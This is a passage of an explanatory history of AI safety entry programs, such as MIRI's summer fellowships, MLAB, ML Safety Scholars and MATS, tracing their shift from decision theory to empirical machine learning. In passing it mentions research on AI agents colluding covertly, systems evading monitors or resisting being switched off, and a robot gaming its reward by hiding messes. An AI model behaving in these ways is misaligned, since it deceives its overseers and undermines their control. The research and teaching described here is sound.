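# How the research focus of AI safety entry programs changed, 2015 to 2026

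## What is an AI safety entry program, and who decides what its participants work on?

An AI safety entry program is a structured course, camp, bootcamp or fellowship that brings newcomers into AI safety research, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Programs differ widely in how much time they require. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course that people take over six days or six weeks; the organisation has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. MATS, a mentorship program that began in 2021, is full-time for ten to twelve weeks and takes place mostly in Berkeley. For summer 2026 MATS announced its largest cohort so far, with 120 participants and 100 mentors, and for winter 2027 it offers each participant $6,400 a month plus a computing budget.

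Many people go through more than one program, so adding up enrolments counts some newcomers twice. BlueDot Impact presents its course as preparation for MATS and other fellowships, and some MATS graduates go on to lead teams elsewhere.

In 2015 the main program taught newcomers decision theory and mathematical logic. By 2026 the largest fellowship placed most of its participants in experimental work on language models, with smaller groups in governance, security and theory. To explain that change, we need to know who chose the content, and programs differ on this more than a reader would expect from their similar websites.

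### Who sets the content

Sometimes an organisation teaches its own research agenda, meaning its published or widely shared view of which problems people should work on, and how. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this in the summer program it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). In their 2019 announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, the two organisations promised two weeks that included a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety".

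In a course with a written curriculum, by contrast, every participant gets the same material, and the people who write it can draw on many groups' agendas. BlueDot Impact's technical course, for example, has units on training safer models, detecting danger, understanding how models work and limiting harm.

MATS assigns participants to mentors, who are established researchers that supervise them. Participants usually work on their mentor's research agenda. Applicants choose among tracks, which are broad research areas, and then among the streams within a track. Each stream consists of one mentor or team and its participants.

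At a camp, the people doing the projects propose the topics. When AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, recruited project leads for 2026, it wrote, "We want you to suggest the projects!"

These categories overlap. Some MATS mentors for summer 2026 said they would assign the project direction, while others would propose several projects and also listen to pitches. In the largest joint stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other groups pitch projects, and participants spend about a week trying some out before they state their preferences. AI Safety Camp is less open than its slogan suggests, because its organisers help applicants rework their proposals and then judge the reworked versions, and ordinary team members choose from a finished list. The founder of Dovetail, a fellowship in mathematical theory, wrote in a retrospective that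 he wanted to mentor people and also recruit them to help with his own research agenda, which puts the program somewhere between MATS and MIRI's summer school. GovAI may give participants the most freedom. Its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* describes fellows carrying out a project "of their choice" within AI governance.

### The research areas

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning agents. It includes decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose, and logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident an agent should be in mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. A beginner's project in this area may end in a theorem. For example, Santiago Cifuentes proved as a Dovetail fellow that an outsider can reconstruct how an environment works just by watching what a sufficiently capable agent chooses to do in it (*General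 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, 2026).

In the argument, taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with an unknown probability *p*. The outsider gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can make one opening move and then land in *s′* at most *k* times in *n* tries of *a* in *s*, or make a different opening move and land there more than *k* times. A capable agent tends to choose the alternative that is more likely to succeed, so its opening move gives information about *p*. As the outsider raises *k* from zero to *n*, the agent's preference switches when *k* is near *np*, and dividing that *k* by *n* gives an estimate of *p*. An earlier theorem covered only agents that never randomise and that see the whole state of their world. Cifuentes removed both conditions. For randomising agents, the proof requires that the agent's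 probability of reaching each goal exceed half the best possible probability by some fixed margin. The error of the estimate then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The proof involves no experiments on trained models.

Empirical machine learning safety consists of experiments. For example, in the 2026 edition of AI Safety Camp, Helena Tran proposed to put language-model agents into market games and study how they collude. Her team would look for when silent coordination turns into explicit agreement, and test whether overseers who read the models' written-out reasoning can catch it.

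Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model. Adrians Skapars's project at the same camp was about probes, simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour, typically by reading its internal activity. The team planned to find out when probes fail on unfamiliar or hostile inputs and try to make them more reliable. Mechanistic interpretability is more ambitious and aims to reconstruct the model's computation. Konstantinos Krampis's camp project, which is in this area, uses language models to search many attribution graphs for patterns that recur across tasks. An attribution graph is a diagram of which internal features contributed to an output.

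Evaluations, or evals, are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Martin Leitgab proposed measuring language models' preferences in a way that yields a ranking, with attention to goals that would matter if a model escaped human control.

Governance covers laws, institutions and company policies for AI. SPAR, another mentorship program, offered a spring 2026 project that compares the risk thresholds in the major AI companies' safety frameworks and proposes a common one. Technical governance is the part of governance that needs engineering knowledge. Joel Christoph's project at AI Safety Camp, for example, is a simulated market in permits for large training runs, where companies may misreport what they do and auditors see only some of it. The team would compare auctioned permits with permits that existing companies receive automatically.

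These areas overlap. Skapars's work on probes is both interpretability research and an experiment on trained models, and Tran's collusion study could be classed as an evaluation. MATS has also used the label "oversight and control" for research on supervising and restricting AI systems, and most of that research is experimental too. Any count of "empirical" work therefore depends on whether it includes interpretability and evaluations.

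### Three explanations and what each predicts

Programs may have followed the field's agendas, with organisers changing the content in response to what established researchers published. MATS gave a reason like this in its retrospective on winter 2023-24, when it cited a "growing consensus" about the value of governance work as grounds for adding governance mentors. The agenda must come before the change for this explanation to hold, but that order proves little by itself. Groups publish agendas so often that almost any change in a program follows one. The evidence is better if a curriculum adopts a particular agenda's problems or methods, or if the organisers name the agenda as their reason.

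Programs may instead have led the field's changes in focus. If so, their participants should have worked on an area before established groups took it up. MATS says its participants "helped develop" several agendas, including activation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity, and developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a model during training. The phrase "helped develop" doesn't show how much of each idea came from mentors. But MATS's size alone makes its influence plausible. It compared its roughly 60 participants in winter 2023-24 with a field of about 500 technical researchers, and its staff worried that backing too many mentors of one style might unintentionally steer the field.

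Or programs may have offered whatever the available mentors worked on. The share of participants in each area should then match the number of people that area's mentors are able and willing to supervise. Areas that the organisers want but cannot find enough mentors for should stay small, whatever priorities they announce. MATS chooses mentors first and then selects participants to suit them, which makes this a serious possibility, at least for MATS.

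MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes each stream as being under mentors "with their own research agenda", so a single new stream can support all three explanations. Suppose a researcher publishes a plan for testing whether AI systems can evade their monitors, then takes on five newcomers the following summer. The program has followed a published agenda and has also offered what an available mentor worked on. If larger laboratories then adopt the newcomers' results, the program has led the field as well. Even a long list of such streams will not distinguish between the explanations.

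Agendas, mentor capacity and organisers' judgement can best be told apart in cases where they pull in different directions. If an agenda has wide support but few people free to supervise it, growth would favour the idea that programs follow agendas, and stagnation would favour mentor capacity. If many mentors volunteer in an area that organisers are trying to shrink, the result shows how much the organisers' judgement counts. Written courses provide another test because they depend less on specialist mentors. BlueDot Impact needs people to lead discussions, but it can add a unit on interpretability without finding an interpretability researcher with time to supervise. If courses and mentorship programs moved in the same direction at about the same time, a shortage or glut of mentors cannot fully explain the change.

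### What can be counted, and why the years do not line up

Four kinds of record exist, and they measure different things: curricula, project lists, mentor lists and participant counts. A curriculum shows how much time each topic gets. The unit list on the page for *The technical challenge with AI*, the opening unit of BlueDot Impact's technical course, allots 2 hours to "Interpretability in practice" and 1 hour 40 minutes to a reading on evaluations. ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning for safety work, gave one week each to mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning and language-model evaluations in its summer 2026 session. These figures are fairly precise, but they show what participants studied, not what they later researched. Project lists are closer to the research itself, but they give a two-person project and an eight-person project one line each.

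Even within one cohort, a research area's share depends on whether one counts mentor applicants, accepted mentors or participants. In MATS's breakdown of its winter 2024-25 program, interpretability made up 28% of mentor applicants, 18% of accepted mentors and 23% of participants. Governance made up 17%, 16% and 10% of the same groups, so someone could use accurate figures to argue either that governance was well represented or that it was neglected.

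MATS has changed what it counts from year to year. It described its summer 2023 cohort by final projects, a fifth of which involved mechanistic interpretability. For winter 2023-24 it counted talks at the closing symposium, of which 52% featured some kind of interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. A year later it counted participants by their mentor's track, and 23% were in interpretability. Interpretability's share may well have fallen, but the size of the drop is much less certain, because the 52% counts talks, the 23% counts people, and a participant in one track can give a talk on another subject. There are smaller inconsistencies too. For example, the winter 2023-24 retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in one passage and 23 in another.

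Track labels are also an imprecise guide to what participants work on. In winter 2024-25, 13% of MATS participants were in "agency", one of its five tracks. According to a MATS footnote, this track included cooperative AI, value learning and "shard theory" (an account of how values form in trained systems) as well as agent foundations, so the share doing agent foundations was presumably smaller. For winter 2027, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks, one of which, "Empirical", covers control, interpretability, oversight and evaluations. The nearest equivalent two years earlier is three tracks combined, which had 59 of 77 participants, or 77%. That total can serve as a baseline for the new track, but interpretability's share of the 2027 track can't be worked out from the track names. The 2027 tracks also overlap, with four of the six entries under "Theory" also listed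 under "Empirical".

The work done under a label can also change while the label stays the same. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 60 MATS participants. He told MATS applicants that his summer 2026 stream was open to simpler methods, such as reading and editing a model's written reasoning, that don't involve examining the model's internals. Classifying his participants under interpretability in both 2023 and 2026 would hide that change.

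Old web pages do little to solve these problems. MATS's page for its Summer 2025 cohort now shows the current seven tracks, including two that MATS introduced only in autumn 2026. AI Safety Camp has also regrouped its projects between editions. It sorted the projects in an earlier round under headings such as theoretical research, machine learning experiments and governance, then divided its work into two areas in a later call for project leads. Announcements and retrospectives that organisers wrote at the time are safer evidence. Where a comparison between years matters, sorting the individual projects or mentors afresh is more reliable than using the programs' own headings.

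## Why did the first programs teach agent foundations and decision theory?

The first programs taught agent foundations mainly because MIRI organised them and that was its area of research. In 2015, MIRI's main goal was to make progress on a list of mathematical problems it had just published, and few outsiders knew the background well enough to help. A summer program let MIRI teach the problems to promising people and identify those it wanted to hire. By 2026, MIRI was offering a fellowship in governance.

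### The summer programs, 2015 to 2019

CFAR, which teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions, ran the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program over three weeks in July 2015 to improve participants' ability to do technical research on aligning a superintelligence. This means getting an AI system far more capable than any person to act in people's interests. The organisers looked for mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. They expected some participants to know CFAR's material well and others to know none of it, and planned for them to teach one another. They put the program together late and would run it only if they found at least 14 good people. One organiser said they couldn't have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had only recently become respectable enough to interest many mathematicians.

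The 2016 program was "smaller and more focused", according to MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016). It lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI wanted to develop the problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions of computer science researchers and give them a crash course in its current projects. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) lists twelve working days, with four spent on rationality training at a CFAR retreat, five on MIRI's research (two on its agenda and three on joint research), and three on other activities such as forecasting practice and one-to-one meetings with MIRI researchers.

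In 2018 the two organisations called it the AI Summer Fellows Program, which ran for 18 days and had places for 20 to 24 participants. The organisers said they aimed to teach CFAR's techniques, clear thinking about philosophically confusing questions, forecasting, and how to do technical alignment research. For the research part they promised crash courses in reflection (how an agent can reason about itself and similar agents), logical uncertainty and decision theory. The dates clashed with several of the main AI conferences, and one interested reader complained that this ruled out attending.

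CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) describes the fifth edition, held in August 2019, as being for "mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest" in alignment. Participants spent two weeks in Bodega Bay, California. The program's four aims were to notice one's own biases, notice where an argument doesn't connect, understand the main disagreements among the field's leaders, and do original research. These aims are broader than a crash course in MIRI's projects, but the organisers still gave mathematics a larger place than in AI Risk for Computer Scientists, their separate series of five-day workshops.

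### Reading groups and a seminar

MIRI also paid for people to study its problems without coming to Berkeley. In May 2014 it announced MIRIx, a program under which mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers could claim the costs of running their own workshops (MIRI, 2014). A workshop could be as modest as some friends reading MIRI papers together and going out to dinner. The name copies TEDx. Scott Garrabrant, then a mathematician outside MIRI, and a few others had wanted to run their own versions of MIRI's workshops, and MIRI asked them to choose a name that didn't suggest MIRI was the host.

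*MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a meeting in Waterloo, Canada, in February 2015. Four people discussed three papers on logical uncertainty and spent most of their time on one of them. Sam Eisenstat thought the group should learn more first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematical statements, because all of the work relied on it, and he offered to lecture. MIRIx groups also formed in places as far apart as Canberra, Prague and Kagoshima. MIRI had closed the scheme by 2024.

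*PDTAI* (Benson-Tilsen and Critch, 2015) advertised a weekly seminar at the University of California, Berkeley, on provability, decision theory and AI. The seminar covered what an artificial agent should do if it finds a mathematical proof about its own behaviour, or if it can build another agent to replace itself. MIRI had hired Andrew Critch that September, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was one of its paid research associates, so the seminar was close to being another MIRI course.

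### The agenda behind the teaching

MIRI released its technical agenda in late 2014 and early 2015. In that agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that testing would not be enough to make a smarter-than-human AI system safe. It gave the example of a search algorithm that was told to build an oscillator and instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A more intelligent system could find much stranger solutions outside the test environment, so its designers would need to understand why it should behave well there.

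Soares and Fallenstein wanted an understanding of general intelligence like the one Claude Shannon gave of computer chess in 1950. Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The full tree is too large to build, but the description shows what a practical chess program is approximating.

MIRI chose problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that were specific to alignment, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI system. It left out program verification, for example, because many researchers already worked on it. This preference for neglected problems greatly affected the teaching, because newcomers were unlikely to have studied the chosen subjects at university.

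The table compares the agenda's six topics with the six introductory workshops that MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists for summer 2015, and with the crash courses that the organisers advertised for the 2018 summer program.

| Topic | Main question | Workshops in 2015 | Crash course in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? | 0 | No |
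| Decision theory | How should an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't in fact take? | 3 | Yes |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should an agent be in statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute? | 2 | Yes |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict? | 1 | Yes |
| Error tolerance | How can designers build an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off? | 0 | No |
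| Value specification | How can an agent learn what people value? | 0 | No |

The workshops and crash courses covered the same three topics, so MIRI taught what its staff were most actively working on rather than the whole agenda. In a review of MIRI's previous year, Malo Bourgon (2016) described value learning as a low priority and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) as a medium one. MIRI added a second agenda, on machine learning, in 2016, but the crash courses advertised in 2018 still drew on the original one.

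The prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle, gives an idea of the decision theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself. If it treats the copy's choice as fixed, it defects. But the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible results are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperating is better. This reasoning is hard to turn into a general rule. If the program's code already determines that it will defect, what does it mean for the program to consider cooperating? And does an opponent count as a copy if it runs the same algorithm written in another programming language, or if it makes the same choice only 98% of the time?

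### A worked example: a distant digit of π

A fellow who chose logical uncertainty would have worked on questions such as how likely it is that the 10<sup>100</sup>-th decimal digit of π is 7. The example comes from an outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Open Philanthropy gathered these reviews before it decided on a grant to MIRI.

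A sensible person who can't compute the digit would say the probability that it is 7 is 1/10, but ordinary probability theory doesn't give that answer. It assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it already knows, and the definition of π settles every digit. So the probability is 1 if the digit is 7 and 0 if it isn't.

Exactly one of the ten statements *D*<sub>0</sub> ("the digit is 0") to *D*<sub>9</sub> ("the digit is 9") is true. A good method has to respect the logical relationships among them, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and the probability that the digit is either 3 or 7 must equal P(*D*<sub>3</sub>) + P(*D*<sub>7</sub>). Those rules are not enough, because a reasoner could satisfy them by giving *D*<sub>7</sub> a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

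The method should also learn from patterns. If the reasoner has computed the first million digits and about a tenth of them are 7s, it should expect about a tenth of later digits to be 7s, even without a proof that all digits are equally common. Pattern-matching isn't enough either, because a reasoner that estimates each kind of statement from a separate record could give "the digit is 7" a probability of 0.1 and "the digit is not 7" a probability of 0.85, which don't add up to 1.

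According to Bourgon, by the start of 2016 MIRI had one algorithm that respected logical relationships and another that learned from patterns, but the approaches "seemed to preclude each other". Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed that year, does both. The paper's abstract, partly reproduced on Longterm Wiki, compares the method to stock trading, where each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to it.

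A trader can then make money from either kind of mistake. If the ten shares *D*<sub>0</sub> to *D*<sub>9</sub> cost 8 cents each, a trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and is certain to receive $1. If the reasoner prices "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for digit after digit, a trader can keep selling those shares and pay out only about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of about 20 cents a share. Roughly, a logical inductor sets its prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Persistent errors of both kinds must therefore disappear eventually, though not necessarily soon.

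### Training and recruitment

Soares recalled in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, an online Q&A, that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein drafted the agenda when they were MIRI's only three full-time researchers. The agenda therefore also described what the available teachers worked on. This makes the early programs a poor test of whether programs follow published agendas or their mentors' interests.

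MIRI could have taught newcomers a broader range of subjects. In summer 2016, it hosted a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where more than 50 people from 25 institutions discussed subjects such as transparency, robustness and how to specify preferences. The workshop on preferences was the most popular. But the colloquium was for established AI scientists, while the newcomers who arrived that June took a course in MIRI's own agenda. MIRI seems to have chosen this deliberately, and recruitment helps explain why.

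MIRI was open about wanting to recruit. Its 2016 announcement described the summer program partly as a retreat where staff and potential collaborators could work together, and MIRI gave finding people to hire as one of its reasons for funding MIRIx. In his review of 2015, Bourgon wrote that the year's six workshops and summer program had together led to two job offers, to Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász.

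Both men already knew MIRI's work before the summer program, though. Bárász had attended MIRI's first research workshop in 2012. Garrabrant had helped start the independent workshops that became MIRIx, and attended the first introductory workshop in May 2015, two months before the summer program. MIRI hired him that December. MIRI later said the 2015 program had helped it identify one full-time and two part-time researchers, but it did not name them.

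Eisenstat's path suggests that the smaller events mattered too. Three months after the reading group in Waterloo, he attended the May workshop where Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about how an agent could use the length of proofs to reason about actions it won't take. Eisenstat disproved the conjecture and then a revised version of it. By November 2017, MIRI listed him among its people. In cases like these, the programs passed on an agenda, and people who came in through them went on to solve or reshape its problems.

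### Critics and MIRI's reply

To evaluate this research in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and consulted four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Its program officer Daniel Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Dewey already knew this research community. FHI, the Oxford institute, lists him and Nick Beckstead, who led the grant investigation, among the participants in a MIRIx workshop held there on the technical agenda.

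Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its research agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. One paper, on getting a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs, was an exception and impressed its outside reviewer.

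The algorithm in one of Garrabrant's earlier papers on logical uncertainty refines its probabilities as it gets more time, but its running time grows double-exponentially with the number of refinements. One reviewer, a professor, suspected that a user who stopped early could not tell how far the current estimate was from the final one. Another reviewer, an adviser, added that the algorithm could be certain of something false in the meantime, provided that it corrected itself later. The adviser wanted to know whether a real system with a fixed amount of computing time behaves reasonably, and preferred research like a recent fix for a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is.

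MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were "generally negative" and thought most of the criticisms reasonable. Its main defence was that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to logical induction, which was still unpublished. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) answered the reviewers point by point. He wrote that MIRI used formal logic because mathematicians already had good tools for it, not because it expected advanced AI to run on it. MIRI also wanted a theory of ideal reasoning before it looked for practical methods. Since earlier theories of ideal induction were uncomputable, he counted even a double-exponential algorithm as progress. He agreed that fixing existing learning algorithms was worthwhile but thought that machine learning researchers would do it anyway.

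Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions that the papers couldn't settle. The first was how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more pessimistic about this than the advisers. The second was whether basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first, and he was more hopeful about this than they were.

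Soares appended comments by Yudkowsky that bear more directly on teaching. Yudkowsky thought much of the benefit would come from getting more people to see simple problems clearly, such as that an AI system may have reasons to stop anyone from switching it off. He expected the "battle for the hearts of future grad students" to depend on ideas like that. When MIRI's solutions looked mathematically hard, he took that as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, the most technical parts of the syllabus were the least likely to be useful in the long run.

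In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the part of the agenda called highly reliable agent design, which includes decision theory and logical uncertainty. He estimated about a 20% chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI, or about 10% after allowing for other approaches. He thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He also said the work had attracted few advocates among AI researchers, which made it less useful for bringing people into the field, as entry programs aim to do. Dewey still wanted some of the research to continue because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it.

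Soares replied that any system reasoning realistically about the physical world will face logical uncertainty, so a better theory of it should help with many kinds of failure. He compared early design mistakes in AI to a choice about how the C programming language stores text, which seemed minor in the 1970s and was still causing security holes decades later. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still counted research on such designs among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

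Open Philanthropy funded the work despite its doubts. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, partly because it thought the money might get more technical people interested in AI risk. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. The following year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, though most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It also recommended a separate two-year grant of $2,652,500. MIRI's plans for that money included a summer fellows program, according to Good Ventures, the foundation Open Philanthropy worked with.

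## How did empirical machine learning enter the programs?

Machine learning entered the field's research agendas in 2016 but did not become the main subject of large entry programs until 2022. Between those years, MIRI recruited programmers for research that deliberately avoided neural networks.

### Two agendas from 2016

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents with machine learning systems. Its running example is a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or earn its reward by covering messes so that it can't see them. Its designers also have to train it when people can check only a little of its work, let it try new things without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and prepare it to work in a factory after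 it has learned in offices. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments for each problem, some needing only a toy environment.

MIRI followed in July with *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Jessica Taylor and colleagues asked how to align very capable systems if people built them with methods like those of the time. Several of their eight problems resemble those in *Concrete Problems*, such as limiting side effects and helping people oversee a system that knows more than they do. Others came from MIRI's older concerns, such as removing a system's incentive to stop people from switching it off.

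Attendees at the colloquium in MIRI's office that summer were already writing code for such problems. They built test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a software collection for training and comparing agents that learn from rewards. One topic was interruptibility, or whether an agent lets people stop it. MIRI credited Amodei, Olah, Taylor and Paul Christiano with ideas that helped start the work. But these were established researchers, and the newcomers in MIRI's summer program were still learning decision theory and logical uncertainty two years later.

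### Programmers without machine learning

MIRI called 2017 a transitional year because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could now speed up the research.

MIRI wanted these engineers to help find an alternative to gradient descent, not to study trained models. Gradient descent trains a neural network through many small corrections, and MIRI wanted a method that was transparent from the start. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Soares thought that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, a general AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align. Anyone who agreed with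 him had little reason to build a course around neural networks.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default. He worried that the results might help people build more powerful AI, and he had found that researchers thought more freely when they didn't expect to publish. He accepted that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate new researchers. It also made the new work nearly impossible to teach to outsiders, who could still read the 2014 agenda.

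MIRI and CFAR started an entry program for programmers, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, in February 2018. In 2019 they described the workshops as five days long and about two months apart. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* gives the length as four days, and one organiser estimated that there were about nine workshops a year, with around 15 participants each. Six to nine workshops of that size would offer 90 to 135 places a year, several times the 20 to 24 that the summer program offered in 2018.

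In 2019, the two organisations wrote that the workshops focused more on computer science, while the summer program was more for people interested in parts of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Workshop participants practised CFAR-style reasoning and discussed forecasting, possible research paths and where the technical problems lie. MIRI recruited largely from groups whose thinking it considered suitable, such as functional programmers, who use languages like Haskell. It also hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer. So the workshops brought in people who could code, but taught them to think about AI risk rather than to train models. The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the pandemic.

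In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), progress had been too slow given how soon general AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the projects. Work on agent foundations continued, including Garrabrant's new mathematical framework for describing agents. MIRI's leaders didn't conclude that they should have been experimenting on neural networks, and they remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives other groups had proposed.

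Two MIRI researchers nonetheless had a large part in the programs that came next. Evan Hubinger spent 2020 comparing proposals for making advanced machine learning systems safe, and began mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. By late 2021 he was mentoring the first group at MATS. MIRI listed a Stanford talk on AI safety by Buck Shlegeris among its public work for 2020. Shlegeris was at Redwood Research by late 2021, designing a machine learning bootcamp.

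### Learning by building models

Redwood and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, ran this bootcamp, MLAB, in Berkeley in January 2022. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) announced plans for about 20 people and three weeks, with an optional fourth week for projects. The aim was to bring people interested in alignment up to date with machine learning engineering. Shlegeris designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy, a coding school Shlegeris had attended.

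Twenty-eight people took part. They programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also attended lectures and did readings. In one first-week exercise, they wrote a small copy of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The exercise emphasized backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how each adjustable number in a network affects its error.

The simplest case has one adjustable number, *w*. The model multiplies an input *x* by *w*, and its error is *L* = (*wx* − *t*)<sup>2</sup>, where *t* is the correct answer. If *x* = 3, *t* = 9 and *w* = 2, the model outputs 6 and the error is 9. The derivative is d*L*/d*w* = 2(*wx* − *t*)*x* = −18, so raising *w* slightly reduces the error. Gradient descent moves *w* a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.01, *w* becomes 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the error falls to about 6.05. More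 steps bring *w* close to 3. In a network with many layers, backpropagation uses the chain rule to multiply derivatives, working backwards from the output, and finds the derivative for every adjustable number in one pass.

A beginner can check this work without a teacher. Raising *w* from 2 to 2.001 reduces the error from 9 to about 8.982, a slope of about −18, as the formula predicts. In the second week, participants rebuilt BERT, a language model from Google, and loaded the real model's numbers into their own version, which would behave like the original if they had built it correctly. Shlegeris preferred small exercises like these to reading papers because the feedback came much faster. Someone working on an open problem in decision theory might wait months to learn whether an idea was good.

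Participants were surprised that the main curriculum contained so little about alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he considered a good way to learn how models work. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) describes plans for a second run with about 40 places, from 15 August to 2 September 2022. This run would probably teach the interpretability of language models more systematically, because Redwood had been researching it since January. Like MIRI, Redwood was teaching what its own staff worked on. Redwood later said that it had no plans for a third run.

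In the same summer, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit led by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, started ML Safety Scholars. The online program was for undergraduates and required no previous knowledge of machine learning. TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that much of safety research was about existing machine learning systems, so newcomers needed to understand the fundamentals. They also thought that no university spent several weeks on AI safety. The program used public lectures from universities such as MIT and Michigan for the first five weeks, then Hendrycks's own lectures on safety. The table compares its planned schedule with what MLAB taught in January.

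| Week | MLAB | ML Safety Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PyTorch, an image-recognition network, backpropagation | Basic machine learning |
| 2 | Building and adapting the language models BERT and GPT-2 | Regression and gradient descent |
| 3 | Training on several processors, reinforcement learning, interpretability | Image classification and neural networks |
| 4 | Optional projects and talks with alignment researchers | Backpropagation and training networks |
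| 5 | | Language processing and reinforcement learning |
| 6 | | Risk management and robustness |
| 7 | | Monitoring models; alignment, including honesty |
| 8 | | Wider social safety measures and existential risk |
| 9 | | Optional final project |

The program began on 20 June and ran for ten weeks instead of nine. Over 450 people applied, the Center admitted just over 100, and 63 graduated, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* (Woodside, 2022). Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, found that many students had thought the advertised 30 to 40 hours a week was an exaggeration. The deep learning weeks were so hard that students spent only about two weeks on safety instead of three. He would have cut the basic machine learning and given more time to both deep learning and safety. Even so, 44 of the 63 graduates said the program had made them think AI safety was a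 more important problem, and one said the opposite. The Center didn't repeat the program in 2023, but it kept a shorter course on the safety material for people who already knew machine learning.

### The first MATS cohorts

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started MATS, then short for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", as a trial in autumn 2021 to get more people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (2021) describes how each participant chose an existing piece of research from his list and wrote a clearer and fuller version of it. Hubinger then used these 10 to 15 posts to decide who could go on to original research.

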